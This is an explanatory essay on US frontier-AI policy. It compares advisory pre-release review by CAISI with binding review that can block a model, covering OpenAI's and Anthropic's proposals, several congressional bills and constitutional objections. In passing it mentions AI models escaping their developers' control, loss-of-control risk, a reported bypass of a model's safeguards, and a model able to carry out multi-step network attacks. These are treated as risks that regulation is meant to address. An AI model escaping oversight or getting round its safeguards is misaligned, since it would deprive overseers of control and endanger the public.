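Defenders can reply that an alarming enough result would lead to action even if CAISI had no power to block. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the president and the security agencies would step in and that the major companies would take the hint. Officials stepped in against Anthropic's Fable 5 ten days after OpenAI published the blueprint.

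But this reply undercuts OpenAI's worry about a gatekeeper. If officials can stop a release when they are alarmed enough, companies already face a government veto in practice, and advisory review would mainly give officials better information for using powers they already have. A defender of advisory review can't consistently promise both that the government will stop the worst models and that no official can stop a model.

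Companies also hold models back on their own. In September, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a launch when its own staff are worried. It is weak evidence that the same developer, or a rival with less money and a later start, would defer to an outside tester it disagreed with.

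Supporters of the deadline can point out that if developers had to wait for a decision, an overloaded reviewer would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones, including models that help security teams fix software. Congress has to choose between risking delays to safe models and risking the release of dangerous ones. Automatic permission is hardest to defend for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies.

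OpenAI's blueprint also calls for federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a "recognized safety evaluation". Read literally, this would bar agencies from using a model if its developer released it without waiting for a late CAISI evaluation, unless another evaluator's work counted. Developers would therefore have a reason to wait for CAISI to finish. But the restriction depends only on whether an evaluation took place, so a company could ignore every recommendation and remain eligible to sell to the government.

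Khan suggests that Congress repair the deadline rule by either matching CAISI's funding to the number of models it has to evaluate or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension would help CAISI handle several launches in the same month, but it would not fix a permanent shortage of testers, because a growing backlog would eventually outlast any fixed extension. If CAISI could renew the extension without limit, it would have a veto in practice, so the law would need to cap the total delay.

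Other changes would strengthen the publicity that advisory review depends on. For transparency reports, Khan proposes a fixed list of required contents, a confidential unredacted copy for a regulator, and someone to settle disputes over redactions. Congress could apply the same rules to CAISI's findings, or have CAISI publish a summary itself. It could also delay overriding state laws until CAISI was ready. Khan's objection about catastrophes would still stand, because a determined developer could release the model anyway. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

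### Who else supports advisory review

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who calls the current system informal licensing, thought OpenAI's proposal was reasonable. According to thezvi, Ball's main reason was that a civilian agency would do most of the testing outside classified settings. He feared that the classified process in Trump's order could turn into mandatory licensing. His support therefore depends as much on who does the review, and how openly, as on the reviewer's inability to block a release.

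Mowshowitz found it hard to object to a compulsory evaluation that had a time limit and did not by itself block a release. He was more worried about the rest of the bargain. An administration might enforce the law selectively or not at all, fines of a few million dollars would not deter large AI companies, and Congress might override state laws and never return to the subject.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supports advisory review as a first stage. In a July essay, he proposed a standards body under federal oversight, modeled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US brokerage firms. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that companies would share new models with this body 30 days before release. According to the essay, quoted in Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, models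 would have to pass the tests before deployment in the United States once the tests had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis thus accepts the argument that today's tests are too immature to decide a release, but thinks review should become binding when they improve. His first stage would be voluntary, whereas the review OpenAI proposes would be compulsory once CAISI was ready.

### OpenAI's interest and its later statements

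OpenAI would benefit from a review that cannot block its releases. Federal requirements could reduce AI companies' profits by slowing releases, as Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) notes, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group opposed to rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI said the couple donated in a personal capacity. The New York Times reported in September that they had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million.

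The blueprint would also burden OpenAI with audits and published criticism of its models, but smaller developers might find those burdens harder to bear. Khan compares the evaluation and audit requirements to a tollbooth for any startup trying to join the leading companies. OpenAI's arguments could be right despite its interest in the outcome, but that interest is a reason for Congress to be careful with the details the company left open, such as the length of the deadline and the definition of a covered model.

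OpenAI's position has moved since June, though mostly on other parts of AI regulation. That month Altman wrote that Trump's order "gets the balance right", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* (2026). *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also urged members of Congress to reject required approvals and to fund more testing and more government scientists. In July Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for a "consistent and repeatable" federal process. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) also argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

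By September OpenAI was more willing to accept rules it had not designed. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national requirements and endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. One of the bills would create a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI backed the outside audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, the same month. In late November one of the bill's sponsors released a summary under which stronger state laws would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. That would give OpenAI less than the single national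 standard it had asked for in June.

Lehane's September post, however, still presented the June blueprint as OpenAI's plan for a federal law and did not propose giving CAISI a veto. OpenAI has come closest to a binding limit in a November 30 post by Altman and Brockman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not specify who would judge the safeguards or what would happen to a company that went ahead without them. If a government body judged the safeguards and the law enforced its decisions, the result would be binding review, which OpenAI opposed in June.

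## The case for review that can block a release

Supporters of binding review want the law to specify who judges a model's safeguards and to let that judge block its release. They worry about a small class of harms that are irreversible and too large to compensate. They argue that a company racing its rivals will give such harms too little weight, so someone outside the company must be able to stop a release. Anthropic, which sells frontier models, proposed a power of this kind in June 2026. By early December, members of Congress had written several bills that would create one.

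### Harms that nobody can pay for afterwards

If a chemical plant explodes, insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, points out that these tools work only if someone can pay for the harm afterward, which no one could do after a catastrophe. The article concludes that only rules applied beforehand will work: licensing, independent testing, and legal authority to halt an activity before it becomes too dangerous.

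The threat of lawsuits may not be enough to make a company delay a risky release. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn an extra $1 billion by launching a model a month early, and the early launch carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times the gain, so everyone else would want the company to wait. But the company can't lose more than the $500 billion it is worth. Its own expected loss is $0.5 billion, half the gain, so it still expects to profit from launching early. Larger court awards would not change its decision, because it has nothing more to pay with.

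Competition makes waiting even harder, because a company that delays a model loses customers to one that doesn't, and the rival's product may pose the same danger anyway. Even managers who want to be careful might therefore prefer a rule that binds everyone. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for companies to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A long pause would also be very expensive for Anthropic, which has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it.

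OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies sometimes choose caution. Supporters of a veto can accept this and still argue that one is needed, because a single bad decision by one company could do irreversible harm.

Supporters also have an argument that would hold even if companies estimated the risks perfectly. The people who would suffer in an epidemic did not choose the risk and can't vote out a company's board. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. But the first of the ten gaps it lists is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Until it does, a regulator with a veto would have to decide for each model how much risk is too much.

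This reasoning applies to few of the harms AI can cause. If a chatbot's mistake loses someone money, a court can award them damages and the developer can correct the model. Most proposals for binding review therefore cover only a short list of extreme risks.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for less in 2025 than he does now. He urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they test those models and publish their plans for reducing risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

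In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei now wants the government to treat frontier models like airplanes, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure rules that would produce evidence for a better law later. He thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview ended that stage. He would consider stricter measures if AI comes to resemble material for nuclear weapons.

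Mythos is good evidence that models can be dangerous in the hands of hackers. It is weaker evidence for the other risks on Amodei's list. He says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may come soon after.

The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see their unredacted risk reports and publish a review of them.

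A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found that the company's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

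The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the company fixes the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic's framework is looser than the comparison with airplanes suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator has certified its design, but the framework doesn't require certification before a new model is released. The developer publishes a system card when it deploys the model and a broader risk report every six months, and the agency steps in if it finds a violation. Unless the evaluator notices a problem while the company is still using the model internally, a dangerous model could reach customers before the agency tries to withdraw it. Withdrawal after release may be good enough for a hosted model, but it comes too late for one whose weights anyone can download.

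Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests that governments could start with a lighter version. In October it privately offered lawmakers a draft bill that is narrower in some ways. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill omits automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework.

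Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement, since the government forced it to withdraw its best models in June without going to a judge.

The word "imminent" could exclude some grave dangers. Suppose a model would help a small group make a pathogen, but the work would take them a year. The company's lawyers could argue that the danger, though grave, was not imminent, yet review before release is meant to catch such dangers early. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

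The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should do this only if the federal law was at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework. The draft may not meet that standard because it sets a high threshold for blocking a model.

### Who has to prove what

A law that lets the government block a release can require the developer to show that the model is safe enough, or require the government to show that it is too dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, the first kind of law blocks the release and the second allows it.

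In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants someone to judge whether a model is safe to release before every frontier launch. A model that failed would stay off the market. He faults the FRONTIER Act because it never requires anyone, public or private, to make that judgment before release.

Sexton also wants any decision to block a model to have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, and he would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use new models before everyone else. A refusal would then often only delay a release or restrict who can use the model. He wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, whether CAISI vets models itself or licenses private auditors to do it.

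The British committee treats the two burdens of proof as separate gaps in the law: the absence of evidence of safety before release, and the government's lack of power to restrict or halt deployment. Filling only one would not achieve much. If developers had to submit evidence but the regulator could not halt a release, a model might launch despite alarming evidence. If the regulator could halt a model but had no right to evidence, it would have to build its own case, probably after the model was already on sale.

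The committee lists irreversible releases as a further gap. The case for making developers prove safety before release is much stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. The committee also suggests giving developers a statutory duty to prevent harm, which would apply even to models that had passed review.

### The bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would create a binding review. Schiff introduced the newest, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10.

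The table compares the three with Anthropic's draft. The entries for the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills follow *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and those for the American AI Security Act follow MeriTalk.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model? | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the company | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
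| What is the test for release? | Government approval | Safety standards set by the government | The NSA's recommendations for that model | No imminent risk above the $1 billion or 50-person threshold |
| Who can stop a release? | The government, through a new Commerce Department regulator | The commerce secretary | The NSA, through its recommendations | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
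| Must a new model wait? | Yes, until approved | Yes, for testing, even before internal use | Yes, for up to 60 days of review | No |

The MONITOR Act is the closest of the four to an ordinary license. Private organizations would assess the model, but the developer could not release it without approval. A late review would delay the release unless the law treated silence as consent. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. Schiff had already argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that Congress should require every AI company to accept independent monitors.

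The SAFE AI Act draft goes further by having government staff test a model before the developer uses it internally, as well as before it goes on sale. This would cover internal use, which reviews timed to a launch miss. CAISI could also order a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

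Most of these duties would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. At the pace OpenAI kept in 2026, several generations of models could appear before the review began. But the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt models.

Whether a late review would delay a launch under the SAFE AI Act depends on where the final text puts the burden of proof. If a model must be shown to meet the standards, the developer has to wait for the evaluators to finish. The developer can release the model before they finish if the text instead requires the secretary to find it unacceptably dangerous in order to block it.

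Press accounts of the three congressional bills mention no duty to publish the reviewers' findings. Under Anthropic's June framework, by contrast, independent evaluators would publish their own reviews and could say where they disagreed with the company.

### How a recommendation becomes a condition

Gottheimer welcomed Trump's executive order in June but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth", according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). His own bill keeps the order's 30-day period and makes the review compulsory. It would work like this:

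1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for covered models together with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can extend the review once, by another 30 days, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports.
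4. The NSA recommends changes, and in general the developer may deploy the model only after making them.
5. If the government does not finish in time, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

The fourth step separates Gottheimer's bill from OpenAI's blueprint. Under either one, government experts might recommend that a company add a filter for questions about pathogens. OpenAI's plan would let the company publish the advice and launch without the filter, while the bill would generally require the company to build the filter before launching.

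Gottheimer says the government should test a model and tell the company "This is OK" or "Make these changes", according to CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*. The NSA could still block a model by recommending changes the developer is unable to make, even though it would never have to refuse one outright, as a licensing agency might. For example, if the NSA asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic considers impossible for now, its recommendation would amount to a ban that the agency would not have to defend as one.

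Much would also depend on who decides whether a company has made the changes. If the NSA decides, it could keep a model off the market after the 60 days by finding each fix inadequate. A court or a second agency could settle these disputes, but that would take more time.

The deadline weakens the bill in the opposite direction. A recommendation that the NSA finishes on day 60 can hold up a launch, but a company whose review is still unfinished on day 61 may go ahead. The same flaw could therefore keep one model off the market but not another, because the NSA was busier when it reviewed the second. The agency might respond by issuing broad, cautious recommendations just before the deadline. Still, of the bills in the table, this one gives developers the clearest limit on the length of the review itself.

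Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing because he thinks private organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances. The NSA has hacking expertise and access to secret intelligence. It also breaks into foreign computer networks, so it would be reviewing tools it might want to use.

### Prospects in the next Congress

The American AI Security Act is before two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence. If Congress does not pass it by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

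They will then face a friendlier Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but that it is still unclear what form AI legislation will take. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation. If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted.

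Some leading Republicans have already considered a power to block models. In September, Senate majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes a bill that would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and allowed the government to block unsafe models. Companies could have challenged a block in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how strong the blocking power should be or who should run the tests. Their bill would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas the bills by Schiff, Beyer's group and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would all leave stronger state laws in place.

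### Can a regulator refuse a model without an agreed test?

A regulator that blocks a product should be able to explain which test the product failed. As Khan noted of the OpenAI blueprint, experts have no agreed test for some of the most serious risks. Anthropic largely concedes this, calling frontier AI evaluation a young discipline and saying that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

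Amodei also warns about committing to a fixed list of safety requirements, based on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. He writes that requirements that matter very little may take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Anthropic can rewrite its own policy much more easily than Congress could rewrite a statute.

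Lawmakers could leave the list to an agency, as Anthropic suggests, and have the agency update its guidance as models change. This would help keep requirements current but would give the agency more discretion, which people who fear political abuse want to avoid.

Anthropic's framework offers another way around the problem, because three of its four grounds for action concern how the evaluation was done. An agency can establish that an evaluator had only two days, or never saw the model without its filters, even if nobody knows how to measure loss of control. It could then stop further launches until the company allowed a proper evaluation. This would prevent sham reviews, but it would not help with a model that honest evaluators tested thoroughly and wrongly found safe.

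Gottheimer's bill avoids the hardest measurements by covering only cyberattacks and weapons, where federal agencies have long experience. But the risk of an agent escaping its developer's control would not by itself be a reason to hold back a model, even though the incidents of 2026 made that risk look more urgent.

Supporters can also reply that weak tests are a poor argument for releasing a model. Sexton calls a finding that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and so wants oversight to continue after launch. If evaluators can't tell whether a model is dangerous, a rule that requires approval keeps it off the market, while one that requires proof of danger allows its release.

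The better choice depends on how bad a mistake would be. A developer can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be too good at hacking, and defenders can repair some of the damage. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the harm could be much greater. So an uncertain result about biology, especially for an open-weight model, is a stronger reason to wait than an uncertain result about hacking.

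No developer can prove that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe, so an approval law that required such proof would ban frontier models. The MONITOR Act would need a standard that a reasonably safe model could meet, such as a specified set of tests and safeguards, and that standard would have the same weaknesses as the tests.

### Could a government abuse the power?

The Fable 5 directive shows why people worry that officials could single out a company. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5, and asks whether officials would have issued the same order if someone had reported a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards. The Trump administration had already fallen out with Anthropic and banned it from the Pentagon in February. Sexton argues that without a published standard, nobody can rule out that officials acted out of hostility, though he doesn't show that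 they did.

He uses the same episode to answer the objection. A government veto over AI models "is already the status quo", he writes, so a statute would replace an improvised power with a predictable one. This is persuasive only if the statute removes the improvised power. If Congress created a license and left export controls as they are, officials would have two ways to stop a model and could use the one with fewer rules. To address this, Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending models, but the company has not published the text, so it is hard to know whether the ban would stop officials from using export controls.

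Anthropic's June framework lists further protections. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy except in emergencies, when it could issue temporary orders that lapse after a set period unless a judge upholds them. It could act only on the four listed grounds, would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and would face quick appeals.

These limits would make it harder to punish a company for its politics, but also to stop a dangerous model. Under the strictest version, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. Even if it had secret intelligence that terrorists were using a model to design a weapon, it would need an evaluator to agree or a procedural fault to point to. The company under review might be paying that evaluator. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning the best ones at random, so that developers can't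 choose a lenient one.

The SAFE AI Act draft would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The secretary could therefore stop a model before the government had finished writing the standards meant to guide that decision. Congress could reduce this risk by making early halts expire quickly unless a court confirmed them.

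Courts are much less useful against favoritism. A company will sue if the government blocks its model without good cause, but it has no reason to sue if officials approve its dangerous model because they like the company's owners. Sexton warns that politicized decisions could let more dangerous models onto the market. The best protection Anthropic proposes is to let independent evaluators publish their disagreements, so that outsiders can see when the government has ignored a warning.

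## The case against requiring review before release

People can oppose required review and still believe that frontier models are dangerous. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously and wrote about it in his contributions to the administration's AI strategy, but he objects to making official approval a condition of release. Opponents like him expect officials to judge models badly, and many think company-wide rules would address more of the danger than a check before each launch.

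### Ball and Frazier's voluntary test

On May 5, 2026, the day CAISI announced its new testing agreements, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed a way to test models early without a mandate. Kevin Frazier directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, and Ball was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

Ball and Frazier argued that the president probably has no power to make companies submit models for vetting. President Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry toward national defense needs. It allows officials to prioritize defense contracts, subsidize critical materials and collect information from companies. Ball and Frazier read the power to collect information as a power to inspect a firm's books and find weak points in supply chains, which is much narrower than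 a power to demand an unreleased model.

The article's shortlist of possible legal grounds omitted export controls, which the government used against Anthropic about five weeks later. The export-control directive restricted a model already on sale and did not order anyone to submit one for testing, so it doesn't refute the article. But the article did not cover the leverage that such a directive gave officials over companies.

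Their voluntary scheme has four steps:

1. A developer gives CAISI its model two or three weeks before general release.
2. CAISI tests the model's hacking ability with evaluations that it has made public.
3. If the model would expose infrastructure, governments or businesses to attack, CAISI immediately tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.
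4. If CISA's director finds that a significant incident is likely to occur imminently, the agency can draw on an existing federal fund to help public bodies and companies find and fix their weaknesses.

The voluntary test gives defenders time to prepare without requiring anyone to decide whether the model is safe. British evaluators had found that Claude Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person 20 hours. Small businesses and local election offices have few people who could prepare for such an attack. Ball and Frazier thought companies would agree to the test because none wants to be blamed for an attack it could have warned about, and because a working voluntary scheme might prevent a mandatory one.

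The plan suits defense against hacking, where a defender can repair a flaw before an attacker finds it. It would do much less against a biological weapon, since two weeks is too short to develop a vaccine and the fund pays for network defense. It also depends on every leading company taking part, including one rushing to catch up with its rivals. Representative Gottheimer similarly argued in November that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

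### Can officials judge a model?

By late June, Ball thought that Trump's voluntary order had become a licensing system in practice. He gave his reasons in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. It opens with a disclaimer that nothing in it is an official or unofficial view of OpenAI, which suggests that he had ties to a company with a direct interest in the subject.

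Ball complained mainly that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. He knew no one in the administration with experience in frontier AI. Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently taken over CAISI, but senior officials fired him within days. The rest of CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time after Mythos and could not communicate with other agencies. Ball expected officials to refuse every broad release until they had a safety standard, and he thought a standard written that month might be irrelevant by September.

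His prediction was too gloomy, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general release by July 9, before the administration had finished its framework. But he was right that companies would have to deal with officials with no published criteria to go by.

A supporter of review can reply that the government should hire the experts it lacks. Britain gives its institute about eight times CAISI's budget, and Congress could fund CAISI at the same level. The government would also need experts without mandatory review, because an official who can't tell before a launch whether a model is dangerous will find it no easier in an emergency, with less time and more pressure.

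The staff shortage is still a good reason to delay mandatory review. If Congress required approval before funding enough reviewers, companies would wait for decisions that the regulator didn't have the staff to make. To avoid this, OpenAI's blueprint would make review compulsory only once CAISI is ready.

### Who pays for the wait?

Ball writes that developers recover a significant share of a model's enormous training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts five months, a two-week hold takes away about a tenth of it. The loss is smaller if rivals have to wait too, because their competing models will also arrive later, but a foreign rival outside the scheme would not have to wait.

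He also warned that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve the hundred or so companies the government might approve. He thought that if investors came to doubt that AI companies could sell to the whole world, the damage could spread to the power and manufacturing projects that depend on demand from those companies. This objection is strong against limiting access indefinitely, as officials seemed to be doing when he wrote, but much weaker against a review that ends on a fixed date.

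Delaying a release can also make people less safe. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them, and most defenders are not on any list of trusted partners. Ball adds that developers learn to build good safeguards by watching many people use them. He thought public use of Fable 5 would have shown Anthropic how to loosen its very tight restrictions on the model without making it more dangerous.

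The best reply comes from Ball and Frazier's own proposal. Attackers can use a new model on the day it comes out, so a short wait before general release can help defenders, provided they get the model or its findings in the meantime. A review that kept the model from everyone would not give defenders this head start. Learning from users helps only with hosted models, whose safeguards the developer can still change.

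### Does a gate protect the largest companies?

Review takes up a larger share of a small company's staff and money than of a large company's. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough technical staff to assign some to government reviews, but a startup with 40 engineers can't spare five of them for a month, and it may run out of its investors' money while it waits. The largest companies are also already familiar with the officials and the rules, unlike most smaller ones.

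Ball's deeper worry is that if only approved organizations can use the best models, those organizations will mostly be ones that already have money and political power, including the federal government. He considers that incompatible with a democratic republic.

Legislators can answer the first problem by exempting small developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, says Congress should not regulate every AI developer the same way, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Requiring review only for the few richest companies would spare their challengers the burden. But a small company could build a dangerous model, and the exemption that helps it compete would also let it release that model without review.

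Exempting small developers does not address Ball's second problem. Fixing that problem would require a limit on how long officials may restrict a model to chosen users, and Trump's order has no such limit.

### Permission as a political favor

A company that launches a new model every few months would need the government's approval each time. It would have good reason to avoid criticizing the president, to hire his former staff and to donate to his causes, even if no official asked for anything. The effects would be hard to prove because a company that keeps quiet leaves no evidence of its reasons.

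Supporters of binding review reply that the government can already stop a model, as Anthropic found out, and that a statute would at least limit how it does so. Ball partly agrees, comparing AI companies with the cryptocurrency industry, where a few years of unpredictable enforcement led even committed libertarians to prefer clear rules. The remaining disagreement is over whether those rules should require a permit. Opponents think officials will abuse any power they can use routinely, and would rather give them one limited to emergencies that they must justify each time they use it.

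### Is a release permit a restraint on speech?

American constitutional law provides an objection to mandatory review that would apply even if officials were competent and fair. If model weights are speech, a law against publishing them without a permit resembles censorship by prior restraint, a government ban on speech that takes effect before publication. Courts are more suspicious of such bans than of punishment after publication, because the public never sees the suppressed material and can't judge whether the censor was right.

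The most helpful precedent for this view concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a license first. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that his source code was speech, since programmers read such code to exchange ideas. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for adequate court review. But the ruling is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

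Other appeals courts have treated code as speech but given it less protection than a newspaper article. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code, but sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but found that the law targeted what the program did when run.

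Model weights are harder to classify. A programmer can learn an idea from reading source code, but nobody can learn one from reading billions of numbers, and the Bernstein panel limited its ruling to source code. Defenders of the speech argument can answer that researchers study weights and that people use models to write and find information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to accept the related claim that a chatbot's output is speech.

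The government's best counter-argument, which follows *Corley*, is that it would be regulating what a model can do, as it does with aircraft and medicines, regardless of what the developer wants to express. This argument works well for a model that can break into computer networks by itself, but less well for one that explains how to grow a pathogen, because a reviewer who objects to the explanation is objecting to what the model tells people. So the government's legal case may be weaker for biology, where the potential harm is greater.

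Even a licensing scheme for speech can be lawful if it has enough safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short fixed period, go to court to keep a ban in place, and prove its case there. A permit requirement for open-weight models with vague criteria and no deadline would be highly vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A 30-day test of a hosted model would be much easier to defend, since the developer is selling a service and remains free to publish its research.

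### The FRONTIER Act: auditing the company

For opponents of a permit, the most detailed alternative in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. California, New York and Illinois had already passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The bill would create similar national rules and add licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

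The bill places more duties on larger companies. The table follows the July version, as set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* and the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Revenue and spending are three-year totals, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
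| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model by the time it is deployed; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain an IVO for continuous assessment |

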